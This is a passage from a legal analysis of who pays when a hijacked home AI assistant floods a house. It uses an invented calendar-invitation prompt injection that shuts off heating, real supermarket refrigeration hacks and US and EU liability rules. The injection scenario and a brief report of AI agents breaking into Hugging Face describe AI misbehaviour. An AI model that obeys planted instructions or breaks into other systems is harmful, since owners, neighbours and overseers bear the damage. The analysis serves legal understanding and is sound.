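The purpose of the ignored update in the invented case therefore matters. If it was meant to fix a problem that appeared after the sale, the company that issued it may escape liability altogether. If it was meant to add the minimum temperature the thermostat should have had from the beginning, the thermostat was already defective when its maker sold it. The maker remains liable and can use the ignored update only to argue that the owner was partly to blame.

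Manufacturers also have a "development risk defence", which covers defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible anywhere, not what the company's own engineers knew. Finland's draft omits this defence, while Germany and at least eight other countries are keeping it. Even where it is available, the defence should fail for a hijacked assistant, because researchers had published attacks through calendar invitations by August 2025, and it does not cover known defects, even those the company could not fix.

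The companies' liability is also limited in time. An owner has three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the responsible company. The right to compensation for property damage expires ten years after the product went on the market, and ordinary updates don't extend that period. Thermostats often stay in use for longer than ten years, so an owner can lose this right while still using the device.

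### The attacker's act and the owner's fault

Article 13 addresses the defence that dominated the Kia and Hyundai litigation, that a third party's act caused the damage. If a defect also contributed, that act neither reduces nor removes the manufacturer's liability to the victim. Recital 55 gives the example of a third party who exploits a cybersecurity vulnerability. If a German court found that a defect contributed to the flood, it therefore could not treat the poisoned invitation as a superseding cause, as an American court might.

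Article 13 doesn't make companies liable for every successful attack, because the owner must first establish a defect. A company can't escape liability by pointing out that a criminal was involved, but it can argue that nobody is entitled to expect a home assistant to withstand the attack. That argument would be reasonable if the attack had required a team of experts and months of preparation, but Nassi and colleagues estimated that theirs took a laptop and less than a day.

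Article 8 of the 1985 directive already contained this rule, so owners of older thermostats can also use it if they can prove a defect without the new presumptions. A recital in the new directive confirms that the rule covers hackers.

Under Article 13(2), the court may reduce or refuse compensation if the fault of the victim, or of anyone for whom the victim is responsible, contributed to the damage. The recitals' example is a person who negligently failed to install an update that would have prevented or lessened the damage. The companies will say almost exactly this about the owner. They would have to show that ignoring the update was negligent and that installing it would have made a difference. Negligence would be easier to show if the owner dismissed five clear warnings about the heating than if the owner missed a notice headed "bug fixes and improvements".

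None of this affects the neighbour. The owner, like the attacker, is a third party to the neighbour's claim, so a liable company owes the neighbour the full $20,000 even if the owner was careless. The company may then be able to recover part of that from the owner under national law.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The European Commission proposed the product liability directive in September 2022 alongside an AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, the second proposal would have created a rebuttable presumption of causality for victims of AI systems and let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. The Parliament's internal market committee called it premature and unnecessary. The Commission announced in its 2025 work programme that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable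 agreement", and formally did so that October. Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament’s Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action* reports that the committee decided in December 2025 not to sue the Commission over the withdrawal.

The dispute returned in autumn 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. In a parliamentary debate on 22 October, Socialists and Greens again asked for AI liability rules. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI to a phone charger that explodes in someone's house, for which everyone would hold the manufacturer liable. She wants an act that also covers the testing and development of AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist and one of the AI Act's lead negotiators, argues that its fines punish companies without compensating victims, who still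 have trouble proving fault and causation.

Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, answered that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act and that European developers are falling behind American and Chinese competitors. Commissioner Jozef Síkela said that the Commission had supported the proposal but that national governments were very reluctant, as Soares (2026) reported in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*. He added that the AI Act and the new product liability directive already cover some aspects of liability. Axel Voss, a German member of Kokalari's own group, defended the proposal in early 2025, arguing that companies faced 27 different national liability laws, according to Stieffatre in *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity*.

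On compensation, Benifei has a stronger argument than Kokalari, since the AI Act gives the owner of a flooded house no claim for damages. But van Sparrentak's charger is a poor example of the gap, because the new product liability directive already treats a defective assistant much like a defective charger. The gap is wider for AI that a company is still testing. A manufacturer isn't liable if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service, and this defence could well cover agents that break out of an internal evaluation. Hugging Face couldn't have claimed compensation under the directive anyway, because it is a company.

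Reviving the 2022 proposal would change less for the owner in Germany. Its special disclosure rules would probably not have applied to a household assistant, which was unlikely to count as a high-risk system, and the product liability directive now has its own disclosure rules. The proposal might have helped people the directive leaves out, such as a company that owns the flat downstairs. For now, each country's own tort law governs fault-based claims over AI (Baker McKenzie, 2026).

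## Negligence: the care each company and the owner should take

Some victims can't use strict liability. A company that owns the flat downstairs falls outside Europe's new directive. In an American state whose courts don't treat software as a product, the owner of the flooded house would need another claim against the platform. Both can still sue for negligence, but they must show that a careful company would have acted differently. The defendants will then ask what a careful owner would have done.

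### The formula for reasonable care

The best-known test of carelessness comes from a barge that sank in New York harbour in January 1944. A tug's crew had adjusted its mooring lines, and it drifted into a tanker, whose propeller made a hole below the waterline. The barge's attendant had gone ashore 21 hours earlier. If he had been aboard, he could have called for help in time to save the barge and its cargo of flour. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand reduced the question to three quantities: the burden of a precaution (B), the probability of the harm without it (P) and the size of the loss (L). Leaving out the precaution is careless if

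B < P × L

Hand was applying the test to the barge's owner, who had also lost property in the accident. He held that the owner should have had an attendant aboard during working hours and so had to bear part of the loss. Lawyers can therefore use the test against a victim as well as a company.

Most precautions reduce a risk without removing it, so the fair comparison is between the burden and the loss that the precaution would prevent. If P₀ is the probability without the precaution and P₁ the probability with it, a company owes the precaution when

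B < (P₀ − P₁) × L

Suppose the platform in the invented case serves a million homes in which an assistant controls the heating. Building and running a confirmation step costs $300,000 a year, or 30 cents per home, and the few seconds owners spend on the requests are worth another 20 cents, so B is 50 cents per home. A flood costs $100,000, counting the neighbour's share. If attackers flood one home in 50,000 each year, the expected loss is $2 per home. If the step stops three-quarters of those floods, because some owners will tap yes without reading, it prevents $1.50 of loss for 50 cents, and the platform is careless to leave it out.

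All of these figures except the size of the flood are guesses, and the probability is the least certain. But a court does not need to know it exactly, because with the other figures fixed, the step is worth its cost at any rate above one flood in 150,000 homes, or about seven a year across the platform. The platform's best argument is that nobody has publicly reported such a flood. The owner can answer that these floods look like ordinary heating failures, and that the same step would also stop a misheard request or a command from a stolen phone. Losses from those also count if the platform could have foreseen them.

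The companies hold most of the evidence. The platform knows what a confirmation step would cost, and the model provider knows how often its model follows planted instructions in tests. American courts generally let the owner's lawyer demand such records before trial. The court also has to judge the risk as it looked before the flood, which is difficult once everyone has seen the damage.

Juries rarely see the formula. A judge usually tells them to ask what a reasonably careful company would have done, and the lawyers base their arguments on the three quantities. European courts mostly don't use the formula, but they weigh similar factors.

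The reasoning supports a minimum temperature in the thermostat even more strongly, since that limit costs little per device and protects against any remote failure. The reasoning is harder to apply to the model, because nobody can say how much another round of training would lower P. But negligence also concerns a company's conduct, so a court could ask whether the provider tested its model against planted instructions, told platforms how often the model failed, and acted promptly on reports. Google took about three months to fix the notification flaw in Gemini. Its own security researchers give other companies 90 days before publishing a flaw, so it would be hard to call the fix slow.

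### Standards, orders and warnings

Companies accused of carelessness often point out that their competitors do the same. In 1928 two tugs lost their coal barges in a storm off New Jersey. Their crews missed the weather reports because the tugs had no working radio receivers, which few tug owners supplied then. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Hand ruled that this was no excuse, because a whole industry may be slow to adopt a cheap and useful device. The platform could tell a jury that none of its rivals asks for confirmation either, but that wouldn't be enough to prove that it had taken reasonable care. If most rivals did ask, the platform would be in the same position as Kia and Hyundai were over immobilizers.

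Written standards give a court a more definite measure of care. Danfoss, a Danish company whose controllers run the refrigeration in many supermarkets, tells customers that one controller has strong security settings by default starting with version 4 of its software. The company cites IEC 62443-4-1, an international standard for secure product development, and European cybersecurity law. A plaintiff could use this as evidence of what Danfoss considers adequate, and ask why earlier versions had weaker defaults. Danfoss could reply that it had offered its customers a safer version.

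In many American states, breaking a safety law is negligence in itself if lawmakers intended the law to prevent that kind of accident. Obeying the law is usually only evidence of care, not proof of it. An order that settles a regulator's case against one company doesn't bind its competitors, but they will find it harder to claim that they didn't know what the regulator expected.

Published warnings affect P, because a company must account for risks it should have read about. OWASP, a non-profit whose lists of software risks many developers use, ranks prompt injection first among the risks of applications built on language models. A platform that connects a model to a boiler can hardly claim not to know about it. A warning can also count against customers if it reached them with instructions on what to do.

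### The attack on French supermarkets

The closest real case is an attack on refrigerators in French supermarkets, though there are no reports that it involved an AI assistant. On the night of 11 October 2026, attackers broke into the refrigeration controllers and triggered the defrost function, which heated the cabinets to about 50°C. Staff had to throw away the spoiled stock, and some stores also reported fires. *Many Hacked Supermarket Fridges Had Reached End Of Life, Danfoss Says* (Hinton, 2026) gives two counts of the stores affected. Reuters reported about 350, while the finance minister, Roland Lescure, told parliament it was about 700 of the country's 10,000 supermarkets.

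Thierry Cotillard, head of the group that owns the Intermarché chain, put the national cost at tens of millions of euros. *Danfoss au cœur de la cyberattaque qui fait chauffer les frigos d’Intermarché* (Lazzaroni, 2026) reports that in Haguenau, a town in Alsace, one store lost tens of thousands of euros and another lost more than €200,000. If the total was €30 million, the average store lost between €43,000 and €86,000, close to the damage in the invented case.

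The equipment worked as designed, but the attackers triggered its defrost function at the wrong time. Refrigerators need that function, just as heating needs an off switch. The attackers did not go through an assistant to reach the controllers. France's computer emergency team named controllers from Danfoss and a competitor, Copeland, among the affected systems.

Researchers had described this danger years before. In 2019 a group called Safety Detective found that anyone on the internet who knew the default password could get into refrigeration systems from another maker, RDM. SecurityWeek reported at the time that an intruder could spoil a supermarket's stock by switching on the defrost function. The trade publication Cooling Post reported that the exposed sites included a Marks and Spencer store in Surrey and a cold store in Düsseldorf.

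The warnings about Danfoss were more specific. In 2025, the US cybersecurity agency published an advisory on three vulnerabilities in Danfoss controllers (Martin, 2026, *Cyberattack disrupts refrigeration at hundreds of French supermarkets*). Cooling Post reported that in August 2025 Danfoss released software that fixed flaws found by the security firm Claroty, and advised customers to keep the controllers' management pages off the open internet. Claroty published its findings on 9 August 2026, two months before the attack. One flaw let an outsider log in as an administrator, and Claroty counted 2,765 exposed devices. Climate Control News passed on the advice to update as soon as possible.

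Many operators evidently left their control panels open to the internet. The insurer Coalition scanned the internet in the month before the attack and found 1,506 addresses showing a Danfoss control panel, 820 of them on French networks. *Piratage des réfrigérateurs de supermarchés français*, on the French site Developpez.com, reports that over 1,300 panels stayed open for months, with 85% on outdated software. Neither figure proves that a particular store was exposed, and Coalition did not match its addresses to the stores the attackers hit. But the figures make it very hard to argue that nobody could have foreseen the attack. Marchive (2026), in *Piratage de systèmes de gestion du froid*, concluded that it was neither unforeseeable nor inevitable.

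More attacks on the night before 2 November hit at least 17 Dutch businesses, along with shops in Sweden, Ireland, Belgium, Estonia and Luxembourg. Danfoss confirmed that the attackers had targeted the same models as in France (B.T.'s *Danfoss involveret i cyberangreb*, 2026). Three days later two pro-Russian hacker groups claimed responsibility, but Denmark's civil security agency thought it too early to tell whether they were involved (B.T.'s *Pro-russiske hackere tager skylden for cyberangreb mod kølesystemer*, 2026). A store that lost its stock in November will have more trouble showing that it took reasonable care than one that lost it in October, because the same equipment had been in the headlines for three weeks.

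### Maker, contractor or store

Danfoss blames old equipment and poor upkeep. According to *Danfoss moves to mitigate cyberattack* (Everitt, 2026), most of the affected units were either products the company no longer supported or current ones running old software. It had phased out one model in 2016 and declared another end-of-life in 2021, and neither still received security updates. Danfoss says it had long advised customers to update supported systems and replace the old ones.

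The big supermarket chains blame their maintenance contractors, according to *Frigos piratés dans les supermarchés* (Baba Aissa, 2026). Martin reports that Intermarché's owner said Danfoss managed the affected systems and should be the one to file a criminal complaint. If Danfoss did manage them, it could hardly blame someone else for not installing its updates. Cotillard said within days that a legal fight over responsibility had begun, and Intermarché has good reason to pursue one because its insurance did not cover the attack. The Paris prosecutor is investigating the crime, but no civil suit appeared to be public by early December 2026.

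Much depends on how the attackers got in, which investigators had not disclosed when Hinton wrote. If they used a flaw that Danfoss had fixed in August 2025, whoever was responsible for updates left it open for over a year. If they logged in with a weak password, the update might have made no difference, in which case the outdated software would not be a cause of the damage.

The contractors' share of the liability depends on their contracts. A technician who agreed to service compressors and check for leaks can argue that nobody paid for software updates. A technician who connected the control panel to the open internet, against the maker's advice, has a weaker defence. Suppose moving the panel onto a private network would cost €500. For a store with €50,000 of food at risk, the move is worth making if it has more than a 1% chance of preventing the loss of that food. By Lescure's count,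 the attack hit about 7% of French supermarkets in one night, but a court couldn't use that figure to judge how likely an attack should have seemed the week before.

Danfoss also bears some responsibility. It could perhaps have built controllers that cannot hold a food cabinet at 50°C for hours, much as a thermostat can keep a house from freezing. Such a limit would have to work independently of the software an attacker can take over, because Claroty showed that a hijacked controller could switch off the cooling while still reporting normal temperatures. A store could guard against false readings with a separate thermometer and alarm.

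RDM defended itself in 2019 by saying that its manual told installers to change the default password and that it had no control over what they did. This was not very convincing, because a maker can force the installer to choose a new password before the system will start. The defence would have been stronger if following the instruction had required knowledge that only the installer had. British law has banned shared default passwords on consumer devices since 2024.

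Homeowners usually connect the assistant to the heating themselves with an app, so they have no contractor to blame. They are still less responsible than a supermarket chain, which can hire people to keep a list of its controllers and check which ones need updates. The legal standard is what a reasonable person in the owner's position would have done, and ordinary homeowners don't read security advisories about their thermostats.

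### Ring cameras and reused passwords

In December 2019 a stranger spoke to an eight-year-old girl in Mississippi through a Ring camera in her bedroom and told her he was Santa Claus. Ring, an Amazon company, said that nobody had breached its systems. Attackers were taking passwords that had leaked from other services and trying them on Ring accounts, which works when customers reuse passwords.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, sued Ring in 2023, alleging that attackers had got into the accounts of more than 55,000 American customers between January 2019 and March 2020. According to the complaint, Ring had several such attacks in 2017 and 2018 but didn't offer a second login step, such as a code sent to the customer's phone, until 2019. Ring made a second step compulsory in February 2020. It denied breaking the law but agreed to pay $5.8 million and run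 a stricter security programme. The case also concerned employees who had watched customers' private videos, so the payment covered more than the break-ins.

The FTC doesn't have to prove negligence. Under its statute, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh. This test is close to Hand's formula, but it also considers whether victims could have protected themselves. The FTC pursued Ring even though customers could have chosen better passwords. That seems right, because a customer may not know that a password reused from an old shopping account has leaked, while Ring could look for the bursts of login attempts that occur when attackers try leaked passwords.

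Families also sued Ring privately, and a federal court in California combined their cases. But Ring's terms of service required private arbitration, so in 2021 the judge sent the claims of customers who had bought the cameras to arbitration. The litigation therefore produced no public ruling on how far a reused password should reduce a victim's compensation. An American homeowner who sues the platform may also be sent to arbitration. The neighbour, who never accepted any terms, would have a strong argument for staying in court.

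An older case helps the owner more. In *Bexiga v. Havir Manufacturing* (1972), a worker lost fingers and injured his hand in a punch press that had no guard. New Jersey's Supreme Court refused to let the maker blame him for putting his hand there, because a guard would have prevented that mistake. Owners could similarly argue that a second login step exists because people reuse passwords, and that a confirmation step exists because people don't supervise their assistants. Not all courts in other states follow *Bexiga*, and many would let a jury weigh both sides' fault.

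Attackers who break into accounts can also harm people who chose their passwords well. In 2023, attackers exploited reused passwords to enter about 14,000 accounts at the genetic testing company 23andMe, then collected information on nearly seven million people through a feature that connects relatives. The company's lawyers blamed customers for reusing passwords, but that argument didn't address the relatives who, like the neighbour under the leaking ceiling, were harmed through someone else's account.

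### What could count against the owner

Comparative fault is based on the idea that people should take reasonable care of their own property. To reduce the owner's compensation, a company has to prove that the owner was careless and that this contributed to the loss. A few states, including Alabama and Virginia, generally bar a negligence claim altogether if the victim was even slightly at fault.

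A strong password would not have helped in the invented case, because the stranger never logged in. Ignoring the update is more likely to count as negligence by the owner, if the update would have stopped the attack. Installing it might have taken five minutes, but an owner can only weigh that effort against the risk if the notice mentions the risk. Owners also have reasons to wait. A faulty update can itself cut off the heating, as Nest's did in 2016, so it isn't absurd to postpone one until after a trip. A platform that could have installed the fix automatically but left it to the owner is in a weak position to blame the owner for not installing it.

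An owner is rarely careless just for granting broad permissions. Most buyers accept the standard settings, and the company designed the installation screen, advertised the convenience of connecting everything, and knew much more about prompt injection than its customer did. The argument that the owner was negligent is stronger if they switched off a confirmation step because it was annoying, or changed the calendar settings so that any stranger's invitation appeared automatically. It is stronger still against a hobbyist who read about researchers taking over OpenClaw and then gave it control of the boiler. That person knowingly took the risk, and a jury may have little sympathy.

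The companies' most effective argument may be that the owner should have turned off the water at the main valve before leaving the house empty in January. This takes a minute and greatly limits the damage from a burst pipe, whatever caused the freeze. The owner could also have asked somebody to check on the house, or bought a cheap alarm that sends a message when it gets too cold. The owner would answer that remote heating is sold as a way to look after an empty house, and that plenty of careful people leave the water on. A jury could reasonably side with either the companies or the owner, especially if a hard frost was forecast.

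If the neighbour sues the owner, the same facts support a claim instead of a defence. The neighbour would have to show that the owner's carelessness towards the house also put the flat downstairs at risk, which wouldn't be difficult with a water main left open above it.

### How long a maker must support a device

The Danfoss controllers that went out of support in 2016 were still cooling food ten years later. Thermostats last just as long, and their owners may not know that support has ended. FTC staff looked at 184 connected products in 2024 and found that for nearly 89% of them, the maker's web page didn't disclose how long the product would receive software updates.

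American law sets no general minimum. Under section 10 of the Restatement on product liability, a seller must warn customers after the sale if a reasonable seller would do so, which depends on how serious the danger is, whether the seller can identify and reach the people at risk, and whether the warning is worth its cost. Under section 11, a seller generally has no duty to recall a product unless the government orders it to, but a seller that starts a recall voluntarily must carry it out with reasonable care. If a court treated a security patch as a kind of recall, a thermostat maker that ended support might owe its customers a warning but not a fix.

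That distinction made more sense for lawnmower makers, who had to find their customers by post, than for thermostat makers, who can message every active device at almost no cost. This makes the duty to warn much easier to enforce. A patch may also be cheap if the maker has already written it for a newer model, but it may be impossible if an old chip lacks the memory for modern security software. A fixed support period handles these differences badly, though it tells buyers how long they will get updates. The EU's usual minimum of five years is too short to cover equipment that people keep for fifteen.

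A maker can also make a device safer by disconnecting it. In October 2025 Google ended support for its earliest Nest thermostats and removed them from its apps. Owners could still set the temperature on the thermostat itself but not from a phone, and a hijacked assistant working through Google's service could no longer reach the heating. Many owners were annoyed to lose a feature they had paid for, but this is a better way to end support than leaving a device online with flaws that nobody will fix. Disconnection would be less suitable for a supermarket that relies on remote alarms to learn that a freezer has failed, so a maker would have to give such a customer time to replace the controller.

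### California's suit against OpenAI

Lecher reported that California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack. The case could show how specific a warning must be before a court calls an AI accident foreseeable. OpenAI could argue that nobody had predicted that particular break-in. The state could answer, as the Sixth Circuit did about the Kia videos, that a defendant can be liable without foreseeing exactly how the harm would happen.

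The homeowner needs that argument less than California does, because researchers had already used a calendar invitation to switch on a boiler, whereas agents breaking into another company's systems on their own was newer. The suit is also unlikely to resolve the question of when a stranger's crime excuses a company, because no outsider had hijacked OpenAI's agents.

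## Dividing one loss among several payers

A jury may find everyone involved in the flood at fault, including the owner. In most American states, it then assigns each party a percentage of the fault. Suppose it assigns 40% to the attacker, 25% to the platform, 20% to the device maker, 5% to the model provider and 10% to the owner. The case and these percentages are invented, and a real jury might divide the fault very differently.

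The owner has to bear their own 10% of the $80,000 loss, or $8,000, under almost any rule. The attacker's 40% comes to $32,000, and because the police never found the attacker, somebody else has to bear that share.

### The missing attacker's $32,000

Under several liability, each party owes only its own share. The platform pays the owner $20,000, the device maker $16,000 and the model provider $4,000, for a total of $40,000. The owner also bears the attacker's $32,000 share, and so is left with half the damage despite being only 10% at fault.

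Under joint and several liability, the companies cover the share of the loss that the attacker doesn't pay. The owner can collect $72,000, the whole loss minus the owner's own share, from whichever company is easiest to sue. That could be the model provider, which has only 5% of the blame. The provider would then claim contribution from the other two companies. If the three split the attacker's share in proportion to their own fault, the platform pays $36,000, the device maker $28,800 and the provider $7,200. Each pays 1.8 times what it would owe under several liability.

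Not every state divides contribution by fault. Many have adopted at least part of a 1955 model statute that gives each defendant a "pro rata" share. Open Casebook's *Uniform Contribution Among Tortfeasors Act (1955)* explains that this means equal shares, so each company would pay $24,000. Compared with a division by fault, the provider would pay more than three times as much and the platform would pay a third less. The best defense of the rule is that its drafters wrote before most states let juries assign percentages of fault.

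A court could also spread the attacker's share over everyone at fault, including the owner. The Alaska Legislature (1985) considered a bill to do this with any share that could not be collected, but the state has since moved to several liability. The owner has a sixth of the remaining blame, so they would bear another $5,333 and collect $66,667. This seems fairer than either main rule because neither side bears the attacker's whole share.

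The European Union's new directive leads to similar figures, because liability under it is also joint and several, with no deduction for the attacker. If the court deducts 10% for the ignored update, the owner collects $72,000. If it finds that the update would have made no difference, the owner collects all $80,000. National law governs how the companies then divide the payment among themselves, and their shares in the table are based on an assumed division by fault.

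| Rule | Owner collects | Platform pays | Device maker pays | Model provider pays | Owner bears |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $40,000 | $20,000 | $16,000 | $4,000 | $40,000 |
| Attacker's share spread over everyone at fault | $66,667 | $33,333 | $26,667 | $6,667 | $13,333 |
| Joint and several, contribution by fault | $72,000 | $36,000 | $28,800 | $7,200 | $8,000 |
| Joint and several, equal contribution | $72,000 | $24,000 | $24,000 | $24,000 | $8,000 |
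| EU directive, 10% reduction | $72,000 | $36,000 | $28,800 | $7,200 | $8,000 |
| EU directive, no reduction | $80,000 | $40,000 | $32,000 | $8,000 | $0 |

The European rows also assume that all three products were defective. If the model provider avoids liability by proving that the platform's design was to blame, the owner still collects $72,000 in the first European row, but the platform now pays $40,000 and the device maker $32,000.

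The neighbour did nothing wrong, so nobody can reduce their $20,000 for fault. Under several liability they would still collect only $12,000, including $2,000 from the owner. Under joint and several liability they could collect the full sum from any of the four, and the owner might be the easiest to pursue because they live upstairs. If the owner paid the full sum, they would then have to seek contribution from the companies.

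### What the states do

Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer's *Joint and Several Liability and Contribution Laws in All 50 States* (2018), a chart the law firm updated in June 2026, lists seven states with pure joint and several liability. In Delaware, Massachusetts and Rhode Island, the owner could collect the $72,000. In the other four, Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina and Virginia, even slight fault by the claimant generally bars a negligence claim, so the owner would collect nothing for negligence. The neighbour could collect in full in all seven states.

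Fourteen states, including Arizona, Florida, Georgia, Michigan and Tennessee, use pure several liability, under which each defendant pays only its own share of the damages. Florida applies it to product liability claims as well as negligence, according to White and Williams' *Joint and Several Liability* (2020). Georgia has also abolished contribution for damages that a jury has divided this way, which makes sense because no defendant has overpaid and needs to recover the excess from the others.

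The other 29 states mix the two rules, often by making a defendant jointly liable only if its share of the fault exceeds a threshold. *Joint and Several Liability*, a list kept by ATRA, a group that campaigns for limits on lawsuits, gives the Texas threshold as 50%. None of the three companies has a share close to that, so the owner would collect $40,000 in Texas, as in Arizona. The result could change if one company filled all three technical roles, as Google does in some homes. Its combined share would be 50%, right at the threshold, so a difference of one percentage point could change what it paid from $40,000 to $72,000.

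California is among the 29, but its limit does not help companies in a case like this. Proposition 51, which voters adopted in 1986, makes each defendant liable only for its own share of non-economic damages, such as pain and distress (Lewis Brisbois, *Applications of Joint & Several Liability in CA Personal Injury Lawsuits*, 2014). A plumber's bill and a new floor are economic losses, so a Californian owner could still collect the whole $72,000 from one company. New York's limit also applies to non-economic losses in injury cases.

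A company that has paid too much then has to recover the excess from the others. Experts in Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* expect defendants in AI cases to bring claims against one another, and one of them compared this to a homeowner suing a shop over a faulty product and the shop then suing the manufacturer. According to Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer, most states allow no contribution after a settlement that leaves the other party still liable. In those states, a platform that pays the owner $30,000 to drop the claim against it alone can't recover part of that from the device maker. It would need to settle the whole claim and have the owner release the others too. The deadline for seeking contribution usually runs from the payment rather than from the flood, so a device maker could receive such a claim long after the owner's time to sue it has expired.

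Alabama allows almost no contribution between wrongdoers. If the neighbour there sued only the model provider and won, the provider would pay the full $20,000 despite being only 5% at fault, and could recover any of it only if a contract allowed it.

### Whether the criminal's share should count

Under several liability, the owner's $40,000 depends on whether the jury may assign part of the fault to the attacker as well as to the companies. Courts disagree about this because the attacker acted on purpose and the companies were only careless.

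Georgia lets a jury assign part of the fault for a loss to an unidentified criminal. *Who Owes How Much?* recounts the case of *Couch v. Red Roof Inns*, in which several people who were never identified abducted, beat and robbed a hotel guest in Atlanta. The guest sued the hotel's owner and manager for poor security, and the federal court asked Georgia's Supreme Court whether a jury could assign part of the fault to the robbers. The Georgia court answered yes in 2012. Texas also lets a defendant name an unknown criminal as a responsible party, within a set time.

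An Indiana case shows how much this can reduce what a victim recovers. In *Santelli v. Rahmatullah* (2013), a former employee of a motel robbed and killed a guest. The jury put the guest's damages at $2.07 million and assigned 97% of the fault to the killer, 2% to the motel's owner and 1% to the guest. The estate collected $41,400. If a jury assigned 2% to the platform in the invented case, the platform would owe $1,600.

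The estate had asked for a different rule, section 14 of the Restatement on apportionment, which the opinion quotes (Indiana Courts, 2013). It makes a defendant that is liable for failing to protect someone from "the specific risk of an intentional tort" also liable for the criminal's share. Indiana's Supreme Court declined to adopt it. Even in a state that otherwise uses several liability, section 14 would require the platform to pay its own $20,000 and, if necessary, the attacker's $32,000, but not the device maker's share.

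Tennessee's Supreme Court took a similar position in *Turner v. Jordan* (1997), where a violent psychiatric patient beat a nurse. It refused to let the psychiatrist reduce the damages by blaming the patient, because the psychiatrist should have guarded against the risk of such an attack. Florida's Supreme Court kept a gunman off the verdict form in *Merrill Crossings v. McDonald* (1997), where the shooting happened in a shop's car park. The legislature changed that rule in 2023 for owners and operators of property, but the change doesn't mention makers of products. If a Florida court left the attacker off the verdict form in the flood case, the other shares would increase to total 100%, and the owner would collect $66,667 under several liability, the same as if everyone at fault had split the attacker's share.

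In *Tegman* (150 Wash. 2d 102, 2003), the Washington Supreme Court tried to separate the damage instead. A man without a law licence had cheated injured clients, and a lawyer who worked for him objected to being jointly liable with him for $15,067.25. The court held that careless defendants are jointly liable for the damage their carelessness caused but not for the damage caused by deliberate wrongdoing. That may work for a series of frauds and mistakes, but it works badly for one burst pipe, because the attack and the missing confirmation step caused the same $80,000 of damage.

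Section 14 seems right for a safeguard whose whole purpose is to stop strangers' commands. The companies are right that someone who floods a stranger's house on purpose behaves much worse than an engineer who leaves out a confirmation step. But the owner is asking who should lose the $32,000, not whether the platform is equally to blame. A rule that subtracts the attacker's share makes a careless company pay less the more vicious the attack is.

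The rule fits the thermostat less well. A minimum temperature protects against frost whatever the cause, so the thermostat's maker could argue that it never failed to protect anyone from the *specific* risk of a crime. A court that accepted this argument would let the device maker, but not the platform, subtract the attacker's share. That would be odd, because the claim against the device maker is stronger.

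### How evidence moves the percentages

A jury can only assign fault for what the lawyers can prove, and the evidence is in several places. The owner has the invitation, unless the attacker cancelled it, and perhaps a history of their conversations with the assistant. Whoever runs the model may have the text it received and the command it produced. The platform's log should show when the command arrived, which account it came from and whether anyone confirmed it. The thermostat may have recorded the falling temperature. With these records together, the lawyers could trace the flood back to the invitation.

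Companies often delete old records on a schedule, so the owner's lawyer should write to all three within days and ask them to keep theirs. In American federal courts, a party that expects a lawsuit must take reasonable steps to preserve relevant electronic records. If it doesn't, and the lost records can't be replaced, the judge can order measures to repair the harm. The judge can tell the jury to assume that the records were unfavourable only if the party destroyed them to keep them from the other side, so a routine deletion wouldn't be enough.

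Sending the same assistant the invitation again is a poor substitute for the logs, because the same prompt can produce different actions on different runs. Gabison and Xian list this instability among the basic weaknesses of language-model agents. The provider may also have replaced the model by the time the case reaches court. Gabison and Xian want developers to build systems whose actions investigators can trace afterwards. In the flood case, if the assistant used several models that passed tasks to one another, investigators might not be able to tell, even from a complete log of commands, which model first accepted the stranger's instructions.

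Suppose the assistant's history shows that it did ask about the heating and that the owner tapped yes without reading. The jury might move 20 points from the platform to the owner. The owner would then collect $24,000 instead of $40,000 under several liability, and $56,000 instead of $72,000 under joint and several liability. Moving those 20 points from the platform to the device maker instead would not change what the owner receives if both companies can pay.

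The liability rule affects whom the companies blame. Under several liability, every company benefits if the jury assigns more of the fault to the attacker. Under joint and several liability, a larger share for the attacker doesn't reduce the companies' combined bill, so they gain more by blaming the owner or one another.

If the logs are missing, nobody can show which layer failed. This matters less if everyone accepts that the invitation caused the shutdown. The command got through because the model followed the instructions, the platform passed them on and the thermostat carried them out. Any one of the three could have prevented the flood, so each failure contributed and the owner doesn't need to choose between them.

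The owner has a harder case if the cause of the shutdown is in doubt. The command could have come from the invitation, a stolen password, a bug in the platform or the owner's own phone. The owner must ordinarily show that each defendant's failure more likely than not contributed to the damage, and without logs the owner would probably lose against the model provider.

American courts sometimes ease this burden. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a third man, and a pellet from one of the guns hit him in the eye. California's Supreme Court made each hunter prove that the shot wasn't his. Four years earlier, in *Ybarra v. Spangard*, it had required everyone who had charge of an unconscious surgical patient to explain an injury to his shoulder. Neither case fits the flood very well. Both hunters were careless, but a model that never processed the invitation wasn't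 at fault, and courts have rarely extended *Ybarra* beyond operating theatres. Europe's presumptions of defect and causation would help the owner more.

Most of this uncertainty doesn't affect the claim against the thermostat's maker, because a minimum temperature protects the home no matter who sent the command. Missing logs can even help the owner, since a defendant that wants to blame an absent party generally has to prove that party's fault, as Indiana's statute expressly requires. If nobody can show that there was an attacker, the device maker can't subtract 40% for an attacker's share of the fault.

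### What the owner agreed to

Gabison and Xian argue that AI providers resist liability because they can't foresee how customers will use their systems. Following the economist Ronald Coase, they suggest that contracts are the best way to divide the risk once legislators and courts have made clear who is liable. Two companies with lawyers might well bargain this way, but a homeowner just accepts the terms on the installation screen.

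The AI company's terms of service leave it with very little to pay. OpenAI's consumer terms in 2025 limited its liability to $100 or what the customer had paid for the service in the previous twelve months, whichever was more, and sent most disputes to arbitration unless the customer opted out within 30 days. Google's 2024 general terms set the limit for American users at $200 or twelve months' fees. Device makers have used similar clauses. Nest's terms already required arbitration and ruled out class actions by the time of its faulty update in 2016.

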